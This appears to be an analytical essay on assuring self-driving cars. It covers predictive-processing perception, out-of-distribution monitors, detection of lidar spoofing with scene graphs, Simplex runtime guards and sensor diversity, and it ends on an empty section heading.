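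Engineers could have two language models independently translate the same sentence into temporal logic, then use a solver to search for a sequence of events that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If only one formula includes a deadline for braking, the solver might return a sequence in which a car starts braking ten seconds after a pedestrian appears. An engineer who can't read temporal logic could still tell from this example which formula is wrong. The method fails if both models make the same mistake, which is likely when the original sentence leaves something out.

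### Deadlines and changing rules

A car's reasoning engine has to be fast as well as correct, because a late conclusion is of little use. Ordinary model checking doesn't show whether the engine is fast enough, because it counts steps and a step has no fixed length. The air-taxi team ran into a timing problem in simulation. Its agent repeated commands because the Java program took a while to carry them out, so the team had to make the agent store the last command it had sent.

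Engineers can do some of the engine's work in advance, for instance by compiling the rules into a circuit whose running time they can measure. For anything the engine must search for while the car is moving, they need to set a time limit and decide what happens when it expires. Slow reasoning is a hazard if the car drives on unless the engine has proved a danger. It is usually safer to make the car wait until the engine has proved the way clear, although slow reasoning then makes it stop too often. Slow reasoning is also a problem during development, though a milder one. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* includes a comparison run with Dafny, a language that leaves most of the proving to an automatic solver. The run didn't finish in the 30 minutes allowed, and the solver's timeouts gave the AI agent little indication of what to repair.

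Rules also change after a car goes on sale. Suppose the original software had only the pedestrian and ambulance rules. Those two never conflict, so the check would have passed. An update that adds the cyclist rule, which is sensible by itself, creates the scene with no legal action. The team therefore has to recheck the whole set of rules after every change.

Rerunning a solver on a few rules is quick, but renewing a large proof can take years. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, completed the proof of correctness for another processor type in 2024. In 2025 it added a proof that programs can't tamper with each other's data, and in August 2026 it added one that they can't read each other's data without permission. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose limiting this work by linking every claim in an assurance case to the evidence behind it. After an update, their software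 would label each claim valid, invalid or uncertain, and engineers would decide what to redo first based on the importance of the claim and the estimated cost of new evidence.

Soar can also learn new rules while it runs, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave learning agents to future work. Engineers could turn learning off before deployment, or have a solver check each new rule against the existing ones before the agent may use it. If an agent learned the cyclist rule on the road, the solver would reject the rule because of the conflict, and the car would keep driving without a rule for cyclists until someone decided how to handle the ambulance case.

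## Perception that checks itself against a model of the scene

A proof about the reasoning module can't show that a pedestrian is missing from the local model. The perception software can sometimes detect the omission, because the local model implies what the sensors should report next. If a van was 30 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago, the camera should still show it in nearly the same place. In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) propose building perception around such expectations, a method they call predictive processing after a widely held theory of human perception.

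### Predicting what the sensors should report

An ordinary classifier reasons from effect to cause: it receives an image and names the objects that produced it. This is difficult because many different scenes can produce the same image. Predictive processing also reasons from cause to effect, in a loop:

1. The system uses the local model to predict what each sensor should report next, usually as objects and positions, not pixels.
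2. The sensor software starts searching where the prediction points, and returns the difference between prediction and observation (the prediction error).
3. If the error is small, the system makes a small correction to the local model.
4. If the error is large, which Jha and colleagues call a surprise, the system looks for the reason before it trusts either side.

Engineers have long used a simple version of this loop, the Kalman filter, to track positions and speeds. It weights the prediction and the measurement by how uncertain each one is:

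new estimate = prediction + k · (measurement − prediction), where k = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²)

Here σ_p and σ_m are the typical errors of the prediction and the measurement. If the predicted distance to a van is 30 metres, give or take 1, and the measured distance is 33, give or take 2, then k is 0.2 and the new estimate is 30.6 metres. Predictive processing extends the idea to estimating an object's type and intentions.

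The Uber car in Tempe had a local model, but relabelling an object could erase its history. Jha and colleagues suggest keeping several candidate models and favouring the one with the smallest prediction error. One candidate might treat the woman the car struck as a cyclist following the lane, and another as a pedestrian crossing it. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres across the road in half a second, so the sensors could have shown which candidate was right, regardless of the classifier's label.

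### A car ahead that vanishes

Suppose the local model contains a car 40 metres ahead, and the next image shows no car. A classifier that handles each image separately detects no car, and the rules allow the system to speed up. With predictive processing, the missing car produces a large prediction error. Jha and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck that hides the traffic beyond it, and refer to a Tesla crash in Taiwan in June 2020. The detector may not recognise a truck lying on its side, but the disappearance of the other vehicles still produces a prediction error.

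A slower reasoning process then takes over, using general knowledge that the detector lacks. Cars don't cease to exist, and this one had no exit to take, so if the camera is working, something is probably hiding the car. The process therefore adds an unknown obstacle to the local model. In other cases it might ignore a faulty sensor for a few images, or move its own car into the shade of a lorry because the sun is dazzling the camera.

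The slower process can also prepare for surprises by adding "ghosts", vehicles that might be behind a truck, with a low probability. Jha and colleagues argue that such additions only take options away from the planner, so mistakes in this reasoning can't make the local model less safe. That is true of ghosts, but not of all their examples. In one, the detector reports a bicycle on a freeway that is actually a picture painted on a van. The slower process applies the rule that bicycles aren't allowed on freeways and infers that the object must be a van. If a real cyclist had strayed onto the freeway, the same rule would replace a correct label with a wrong one.

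The 2020 paper is purely conceptual. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) tests one part of that approach, a program called the Apperception Engine that assumes objects continue to exist while out of sight. In 20 puzzles, objects moved along the rows of a grid and sometimes hid one another. The program worked out the hidden positions with 90 percent accuracy, but real traffic is far harder. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends the two-speed design but treats assured perception as a long-term challenge.

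### TrinityAI layer by layer

SRI International, the research institute where Jha and colleagues worked, developed these ideas into a system called TrinityAI, later with funding from DARPA's ANSR programme. Jha, in *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, presents it as three layers, shown here with driving examples:

| Layer | Method | Passes up | Predicts for the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
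| Symbolic | Logic programming, with background knowledge and the goals of the mission | The overall situation, such as "the lane ahead is blocked" | Movements and activities |
| Subsymbolic | Large models that handle several kinds of data | Activities, such as "the van is overtaking" | Objects and simple concepts |
| Neural | Classifiers that model what each class of object looks like | Objects, such as "van" | – |

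Each layer should output a probability distribution, because two bare labels can only match or differ. The system can then measure how far apart the prediction and the observation are. One measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With p(c) for the observed probability of class c and q(c) for the predicted one, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ_c p(c) · log( p(c) / q(c) )

Suppose the upper layers predict a van with probability 0.95 and a bicycle with probability 0.05. If the classifier assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is only 0.02. If the painted bicycle leads it to assign 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.91, which is a surprise the system has to resolve.

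KL divergence ignores how far apart two positions are. If the prediction puts a car at exactly 30 metres, a reading of exactly 31 and one of exactly 60 both give an infinite divergence. The Wasserstein distance, which Jha also lists, measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 metre for the reading of 31 and 30 metres for the reading of 60.

The name TrinityAI has covered several designs. *Lightning Talk* (Jha, 2023) uses a large language model in the top layer instead of logic programming. SRI has since moved to an assembly of models that exchange conclusions and check one another, which *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models* (Jha, 2025) calls SANSHA. Jha illustrates how such an exchange can go wrong. One model outputs that a person in military gear is ready to take a shot, meaning a photograph. Another gives only 30 percent confidence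 that the person is holding a gun. A third combines these outputs and classifies the person as a threat, because it has misinterpreted "shot" and dropped the second model's uncertainty.

### What the occlusion results measure

TrinityAI's best-known results concern partly hidden objects. They come from talk slides, and the results table appears as early as a 2022 set, *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*. The task was to assign marked objects to one of six classes in nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The baseline was ResNet, a standard image network, and TrinityAI also used neighbouring objects as clues.

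| System | Share of object hidden | Overall accuracy | Bicycles | Motorcycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 88.65% | 57.24% | 61.31% |
| Baseline | 30% | 83.24% | 12.52% | 20.90% |
| Baseline | 50% | 79.17% | 2.36% | 12.48% |
| TrinityAI | None | 95.51% | 66.25% | 73.37% |
| TrinityAI | 30% | 94.70% | 66.66% | 65.40% |
| TrinityAI | 50% | 93.13% | 31.36% | 64.88% |

At 50 percent occlusion, TrinityAI lost about 2.4 points of overall accuracy, and the baseline lost 9.5. Half a bicycle may be hard to identify by itself, so the surrounding objects plausibly helped TrinityAI.

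Both systems did badly on bicycles, but this has little effect on the overall figures because bicycles made up only 1.04 percent of the samples. The baseline failed on nearly all of them, which accounts for just 0.6 of the 9.5 points it lost. TrinityAI did much better but still mislabelled more than two-thirds of the half-hidden bicycles, which matters more for a car than the overall 93 percent.

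The 2022 slides describe the table as a test of a graph network, a neural network that passes information between neighbouring objects. The figures therefore predate the version with large multimodal models and logic programming, and don't measure what those layers add. The test also supplied the location of every object, so it doesn't show whether the system would detect a hidden cyclist. The slides leave out how the team produced the occlusion and how much the results varied between training runs.

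### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Prediction errors are a poor check on perception when an input is unlike anything in the training data, because the prediction may be as unreliable as the observation. The network's confidence doesn't help much either, since it is often very high on such out-of-distribution inputs.

Researchers therefore compute separate scores of how unusual an input is. Roy, Cobb and colleagues use two in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*. The first measures how far the network's internal features are from those typical of the class it predicted. The second measures how far each feature's contribution to the prediction is from what is typical for that class. On a network trained to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles, the monitor rejected 84 percent of pictures of house numbers when set to accept 95 percent of familiar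 pictures. The best of three earlier methods rejected 73 percent. In some other pairings of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an earlier method did slightly better.

Different scores detect different kinds of unfamiliarity, so it is natural to combine them, but simply adding them can fail. Jha gives an example with two independent scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. For familiar inputs, both have an average of 0. For a certain kind of unfamiliar input, the first average rises to +1 and the second falls to −1. Writing N(average, variance) for a bell curve:

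familiar: T₁ + T₂ ~ N(0 + 0, 1 + 1) = N(0, 2)
unfamiliar: T₁ + T₂ ~ N(1 − 1, 1 + 1) = N(0, 2)

The two distributions are identical, so no threshold on the sum can separate the inputs. A threshold with a 5 percent false-alarm rate also flags only 5 percent of the unfamiliar inputs. Changing the shifts to +3 and −3 wouldn't help.

The remedy is to test each score separately and raise an alarm if either test flags the input. If each test flags at most 2.5 percent of familiar inputs for unusually high or low scores, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed 5 percent. Together, the tests then detect about 20 percent of inputs shifted by one standard deviation and 95 percent of those shifted by three.

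The bell curves are only for illustration, since nobody knows the true distribution of the scores. The method Jha describes, by Magesh and colleagues, instead ranks each new score among scores from familiar calibration images, as in conformal prediction. If N is the number of calibration images and r of them have scores at least as unusual as the new one, the p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (N + 1)

and a test fails when p is small enough. With five tests and a total false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the simplest scheme sets the limit for each test at 1 percent, which requires at least 99 calibration images.

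At ten images a second, however, a 5 percent rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the same scheme would need about 180,000 calibration images. The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not the number of unfamiliar inputs the tests miss, which depends on whether at least one of the scores responds to them.

### Familiar objects in the wrong surroundings

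A detector that examines only the animal cannot tell that an elephant in a living room is out of place. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) compares two predictions for each object. One network predicts the class from the object alone, and another also uses the types, sizes and positions of its neighbours. If the KL divergence between the predictions is high, the object is probably out of context.

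The team tested this on about 106,000 images, made by pasting objects into photographs where they didn't belong. The score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen out-of-context object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The full method scored 0.980, and a version without the part that models relations between labels scored 0.589.

Using low confidence as a warning sign scored 0.043, so far below chance that the opposite rule, treating high confidence as suspicious, would have scored 0.957. The pasted objects may therefore have differed from the others in some way unrelated to context, for instance because the team pasted them in whole while other objects were partly hidden. If so, the pasting may also explain part of the 0.980 score.

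A later SRI method uses large pretrained models and needs no training of its own. Jha's slides compare it with this earlier graph network and with a vision-language model used alone:

| Method | Score on MIT-OOC | Score on IJCAI22-OOC |
|---|---|---|
| Later method | 90.82 | 87.26 |
| Graph network | 73.29 | 84.85 |
| Vision-language model alone | 23.45 | 26.78 |

The slides don't give the unit. The second dataset appears to be the pasted images, but the graph network scores 84.85 in the slides and 0.980 in its own paper, so the measure or the test must have changed. The advantage over the graph network is large on the first dataset and small on the second.

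Jha lists quantitative reasoning as a key weakness of the approach, and the 2025 slides add spatial and temporal reasoning. General knowledge is enough to notice that an elephant doesn't belong indoors, but a system needs numbers to notice that a car in its usual place on a road is twice the normal size or moving impossibly fast. A planner needs the same numbers to decide when to brake.

### Comparing scene graphs from two sensors

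Relations between objects can also expose deliberate attacks. In *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) study an attacker who alters lidar data to make a vehicle appear nearer or further away. A camera can't measure distance directly, and an object that moves straight away from it stays in almost the same part of the image. The attacker can therefore shift a car's apparent position by more than 40 metres while its outline from the lidar still overlaps its outline from the camera almost perfectly, so a check that compares the two outlines misses the attack.

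Hallyburton and Pajic turn each sensor's data into a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them, such as "van, in front of, truck". They use a vision-language model to build the graph from the camera image and geometric rules to build it from the lidar data. Their design first checks each graph against physics and common sense, then compares the two. In a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the attacker moved the van. This exposed the attack because the camera and lidar graphs then showed the van in different positions relative to the truck.

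This feasibility study analyses one such scene in detail and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The relations are also coarse, so if the attacker moved the van by ten metres without passing another vehicle, "in front of" might still be true in both graphs. The camera graph can be wrong too. SRI tested eight vision-language models on spatial relations in driving scenes, and Jha reports that the models' abilities were limited until the team trained them for the task.

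### When expectations override the evidence

All these methods rely on the scene model being mostly right. If it is confidently wrong, it may overrule a sensor that is correct. Roy and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. On the pasted images, they measured how often their network named objects correctly with and without the part that models context:

| Objects | Without context | With context |
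|---|---|---|
| In their usual surroundings | 77% | 98% |
| Out of context | 69% | 30% |
| All | 76% | 93% |

Context improved the overall figure by 17 points, but it turned a right answer into a wrong one for at least 39 percent of the out-of-context objects. Acharya and colleagues report the same detection scores but write that leaving out the context part made both kinds of object harder to recognise, which conflicts with this table. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also found, in a test on partly hidden vehicles, that models that gave context little or no weight did better than one that weighted it equally with the object.

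Going back to one-way classification would not solve this, because ordinary networks absorb expectations about context from their training images. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five families of modern vision models on objects with typical and unusual neighbours, such as a skateboard with a person or with a cat. Scores were 5 to 11 points lower with unusual neighbours. Larger models still had a gap, though a smaller one, and more pretraining data did not narrow it. In these networks, nobody can separate the expectation from the evidence. Roy and colleagues' monitor computes both answers and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

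How much a wrong expectation delays the car depends on how strong it is. Suppose a detector reports a person in 95 percent of images that contain one and in 1 percent of those that don't, with independent errors. Each report then multiplies the odds that a person is there by 95:

| Initial probability of a person | After 1 report | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 47% | 99% | 99.99% |
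| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0095% | 0.89% | 46% | 99% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A planner that brakes at a probability of 0.1 percent, the threshold calculated earlier for a very serious mistake, would brake after the first report in the top row and after the second in the middle row. At ten images a second, the stronger expectation in the middle row delays braking by a tenth of a second. In the bottom row, the car never brakes, however many reports arrive. Uber's planner had a similar assumption built in, because it did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

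Designers can avoid the case in the bottom row by never letting the probability of a dangerous object fall to zero. They can also make the planner respond to the KL divergence between the detector's output and the model's prediction. If the model gives a person zero probability and the detector gives any other value, the updated belief stays at zero but the divergence is infinite, so a car that slows down whenever the divergence is high would still slow down.

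Neither measure helps if the sensor software has the same blind spot as the model. Jha and colleagues describe a system that can't see red cars. Neither its sensors nor its local model registers them, so its predictions match its sensor data until it hits one. They propose looking for such faults by driving a few million miles in simulation and comparing the system's local model with the simulated world. This can reveal the problem with red cars only if the simulator contains red cars and renders them as a real camera would. Adding radar, which doesn't depend on colour, would produce a mismatch between the predictions and the sensor data, unless the software had learned to ignore radar echoes that the camera doesn't confirm.

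## Guards that check actions at run time

If the sensor software and the local model share a blind spot, as in the red-car example, comparing one with the other won't reveal it. Engineers can still limit the damage by placing a guard between the learned components and the controls. The guard checks each proposed action before the car carries it out, and can override it. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as an alternative or addition to advance verification. Unlike verification, the guard has to check only the circumstances the car actually meets, not every one it might meet.

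### How the Simplex design works

The best-known design for such guards is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has verified with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. In a car, the main controller might be a complete driving system with neural networks for perception and planning, while the backup does nothing except brake to a halt. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

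1. The main controller proposes an action, such as holding the present speed.
2. The monitor predicts what state the car would be in at the next check if it carried out that action.
3. If the backup could still keep the car safe from that state, the car carries out the action.
4. If not, the backup takes control immediately.

Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the car safe indefinitely, and x′ the predicted state. The rule, which *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives in similar form, is

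action = the main controller's proposal if x′ is in S, otherwise the backup's action

A car that starts in S never leaves it, because every action that passes the check leads to another state in S, and the backup stays within S once it has control. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the main controller, so developers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) counts this among the design's main benefits.

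A system that returns control to the main controller as soon as the car is safe again may switch rapidly between the main and backup controllers. Some designs therefore leave the backup in charge until the car meets a separate condition, such as coming to a complete stop. Others use a shield, which rejects or modifies individual actions but leaves the main controller in charge. Zheng and colleagues describe all these arrangements as separating capability from authority.

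### Switching while the car can still stop

A guard has to act while the system is still in S, the set of states from which a controller can keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The car has not yet hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at v = 13.4 metres per second (30 mph). The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, during which the car keeps its speed, and then slow it at 7 m/s². If the main controller proposes an acceleration u, the speed at the next check will be v′ = v + 0.1u, and the monitor should allow the action only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

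0.1v + 0.005u + 0.2v′ + v′²/(2 × 7)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the last two are the distance the backup needs to stop it from there.

| Proposed action | Speed at next check | Distance needed now |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 13.4 m/s | 16.8 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 13.7 m/s | 17.5 m |

At 17 metres from the obstacle, the monitor would let the car hold its speed but not accelerate. If the monitor did not intervene until the car was 10 metres away, the car would hit the obstacle at almost 20 mph, even if the backup worked perfectly.

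The calculation has to use a braking rate that engineers can guarantee. If they can guarantee only 5 m/s², the car needs 22 metres to be allowed to hold its speed, so the guard takes over about five metres earlier, even when the brakes perform better. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for mobile robots. While the robot is running, the system uses current conditions to calculate the region from which recovery is certain, and chooses among several backup controllers to enlarge that region.

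A guard can also fail because the main controller makes repeated proposals. Many planners generate a list of candidate actions and submit the next one whenever the guard rejects the last. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a statistical check that wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe actions. If every candidate is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the guard accepts at least one is 40 percent after ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10) and 92 percent after fifty. They instead have the guard compute the whole set of acceptable actions before it receives any proposals. The risk is then the probability that this set contains an unsafe action, however many candidates the planner submits.

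### Guarding the learned parts or assuring them

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two views of how to assure a system with learned parts. In the dependability view, which is closer to their own, developers trust those parts as little as possible and rely on guards. In the trustworthiness view, developers try to assure the learned parts themselves through careful training, testing, analysis and built-in restrictions. Robustness proofs and the remedies for reasoning shortcuts belong to the second approach.

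A small guard can make a system more dependable because engineers can understand the guard completely. Nobody understands a large network well enough to predict its failures, and no feasible amount of testing can make up for that. The guard also protects against faults that nobody has thought of, because it applies the same check whatever led the main controller to propose driving into an obstacle. Safety engineers gained experience with this approach when they had to build critical systems around purchased software of uncertain quality.

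The case for trustworthiness is that simple guards address too few hazards and interrupt operation too much. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves supply much of the evidence. They cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which a forward-collision guard addresses. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, which a collision guard isn't designed to prevent. Better perception could detect many hazards earlier and avoid them less abruptly.

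DARPA's ANSR programme, for which Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their report, starts from a similar concern. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* explains that fallback recovery keeps an autonomous system safe, but a system that falls back often may not complete its mission. The only established way to repair a learned component is to retrain it, which may not remove the defect. The programme therefore aims to build better components by combining learning with symbolic knowledge.

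Bloomfield and Rushby object that work in the trustworthiness tradition often fails to assess realistically what harm a system could do and how much confidence is needed to rule it out. They still expect real systems to combine the trustworthiness and dependability views, but to differ in how much their assurance cases rely on the learned parts. Where a simple guard can cover the main hazards, the dependability view has the stronger argument, because engineers have already used its methods successfully. Guarding a system on an open street is much harder, because the guard must detect where people are.

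### Guards with and without learned perception

An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a defined block of airspace, called a geofence. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and turn it back. This guard needs no neural network, so engineers can assure it by established methods, however unreliable the aircraft's main controller is. They can sometimes change another system's task so that its guard needs no neural network either. For instance, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't have to recognise pedestrians and cyclists.

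Engineers commonly protect people on a shared street by adding a guard that checks a vehicle's planned actions against explicit rules. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples include Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which is meant to keep a car from creating unsafe situations, and REDriver, which compares planned paths with Chinese traffic law. They object that such guards use the same local model as the main system, so a guard will approve a path towards a pedestrian whom perception has missed, even if engineers have fully verified the guard's program.

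Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, study a guard for cars that uses no learned perception. It groups lidar points into obstacles by geometry alone, without classifying them. The guard is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the grouping method. Lower obstacles therefore have to be closer before detection is certain, which limits how fast the car can go and still always stop in time.

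The team tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and a deliberate fault that made the main system ignore an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unguarded car hit it every time and the guarded car never did. When the obstacle was harmlessly in the next lane, the unguarded car finished every run, but the guarded car finished only one in ten because it kept making emergency stops. The researchers then gave the guard access to the main system's learned lane detection, so the guard could ease off the accelerator instead of braking for obstacles in the next lane. This raised the completion rate to 70 percent.

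Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane data does not weaken the guarantee against missed obstacles, provided that lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection. Independence is questionable here, because one end-to-end network produces both outputs from the same sensor data. If a single fault shifted the lane boundary and also hid the obstacle, the guard might only ease off the accelerator when it should brake. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a person walking across the road.

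Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any guard with imperfect information. Suppose driving on is safe in one scene and unsafe in another. Let δ measure how different the guard's data are in the two scenes, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. Then

chance of wrongly allowing the car to drive on ≥ chance of rightly allowing it − δ

For example, if a cloud of steam and a person produced identical sensor data, a guard that let the car drive through steam 99 percent of the time would also let it drive at the person 99 percent of the time. The guard needs better sensors or better interpretation of their data to tell the two apart, because a different decision rule can't do it. On a street, the best interpretation usually comes from learned perception.

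### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight ways to combine these elements. In the table below, the action guard checks plans against a local model built by learned perception, and the backup guard is conventional software with its own simple sensing.

| | Learned perception | Action guard | Backup guard | Overall assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system | None | None | None |
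| 2 | One system | None | One | Yes |
| 3 | One system | Uses the main local model | None | None |
| 4 | One system | Uses the main local model | One | Yes |
| 5 | Two different systems with separate local models | Uses the second local model | None | None |
| 6 | Two different systems feeding one local model | Uses the combined model | None | Weak |
| 7 | Two different systems feeding one local model | Uses the combined model | One | Yes |
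| 8 | Two different systems feeding one local model | Uses the combined model | Several, each for particular conditions | Yes |

Every design with a "yes" has a backup guard that works without learned perception. The "yes" covers only the hazards that this guard can detect and prevent. Those hazards may account for nearly the whole safety case for a geofenced aircraft, but for a car they may include little more than forward collisions. The additional perception systems and action guards mainly make the backup's interventions rare.

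### How much a second system adds

The "weak" rating in the table rests on diversity, the idea that two systems built differently will seldom fail together. Suppose each of two perception systems misses a pedestrian once in 10^4 demands. The chance that both miss the same one is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If two systems each fail at a rate of 10^-4 and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-8. But if at least 1 percent of the first system's failures happen in scenes that also make the second fail, such as a person in dark clothing on an unlit road, the joint rate is at least 10^-4 × 0.01 = 10^-6, which is a hundred times higher.

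Diversity is attractive because it seems to save a lot of testing. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) show in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* that 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below p requires about 3/p tests without a failure. That is 30,000 tests when p is 10^-4 and 300 million when p is 10^-8.

However, the claim that the two systems fail independently also needs evidence. To show that the second system fails on fewer than 1 percent of the first system's failures, testers would have to collect about 300 of those failures and find that the second system handled them all. If the first system fails once in 10^4 demands, this takes three million demands and supports a joint failure rate of only 10^-6. If the systems were independent, the second would fail on 10^-4 of the first's failures. Demonstrating that takes 30,000 failures, or 300 million demands,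 which is as many as testing the pair directly would take.

Experiments give little reason to assume that errors are independent. Knight and Leveson, as summarised in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), found that separately written versions of a program can fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed in their training data, design and starting weights. Even among the most diverse classifiers, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, compared with zero for independent errors. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object helped more, though it still fell well short of what independent systems would achieve. The classifier experiments used small academic image collections, so the 0.60 figure may not apply to a car.

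More recent results for language models are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and all of them were wrong on 1.6 percent of the questions. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, independent failures would have made all 15 wrong on only about one question in 33,000. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on calculation problems, but argues that a combination could still do better than any one model because their errors overlap only partly.

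Using different types of sensor helps against some faults, since sunlight that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a calibration fault can shift the apparent positions of objects while every sensor still seems healthy, and that a software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they question whether anyone can show how much more reliable in a particular case. They also see no feasible way to validate independence beyond modest confidence.

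### Layers of protection

Nuclear power plants use diversity, but their final safety claim doesn't rely on it. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps the plant running. If the plant still violates its safety parameters, a shutdown system begins a safe shutdown. The assurance case relies on the shutdown system. The limitation system is useful because it makes shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, less frequent.

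A car could have the same three layers. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup can't classify the object and would brake hard when the car got close. A middle layer, which also uses learned perception but handles only safety, could change lanes earlier as a precaution. If it resolved nine out of ten such situations, emergency stops would be a tenth as frequent. Nobody would have to prove that the middle layer almost never fails, because the car would still have the emergency backup.

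The backup can also be less crude if it doesn't have to suit every road. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain into much narrower sets of conditions, which they call micro-ODDs, each with its own backup guard. In dense traffic, the guard might combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed gradually. A detector would select the guard, and would itself need assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the type of road may be simple enough to assure. But if the detector is wrong, the car has a guard designed for other conditions, so the detector could become a single point of failure for all the guards.

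### False alarms and failed recoveries

The best-documented guard in service is probably the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive, and the system rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The guard uses stored terrain data, so it doesn't have to recognise the ground in a camera image.

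Its developers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot had told them that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A guard for a car has an equally narrow window in which to act, and a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Uber dealt with false alarms in a dangerous way, by delaying emergency braking for one second.

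Learned monitors can produce far too many false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) describes one that wrongly flagged 8.29 percent of images during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. Filtering the alarms over time cut this to 0.98 percent, which the paper describes as stable enough for practical use. At ten images a second, that rate would still mean about 350 false flags an hour, although many would probably come in clusters. Filtering also tends to delay real alarms. Monitors can also miss errors, and *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a monitor less complex than the main perception system can detect only some of that system's errors.

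A correct alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. *RESCUE* (2026) judged robot monitors by whether their interventions improved the outcome. Real monitors did better than random alarms of the same frequency in only five of 15 comparisons. Even a decoy monitor with a deliberately inverted signal beat random alarms in all four test settings, so beating them is weak evidence that a monitor works. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed 30 failures of a guarded car in tests with randomised faults. In all 30, the fallback started but could not recover the situation, and 24 involved a safety failure as well as a failed mission. Dense traffic contributed by leaving the fallback little room to recover. In Simplex terms, the car was probably already outside S when the fallback took over.

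Interventions and near misses also provide information for the assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are run-time checks on the lesser claims that support a critical one. If the critical claim is that a car won't hit pedestrians, a lesser claim might be that it stays at least one metre away from them. Repeated violations by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest a mistake in the design or the assurance case, which engineers may be able to correct before anyone is hurt. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, sets extensive requirements for such indicators. The rate at which the backup guard intervenes would also be a useful indicator, because every justified intervention means that the other layers have failed.

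### The GURU ablation

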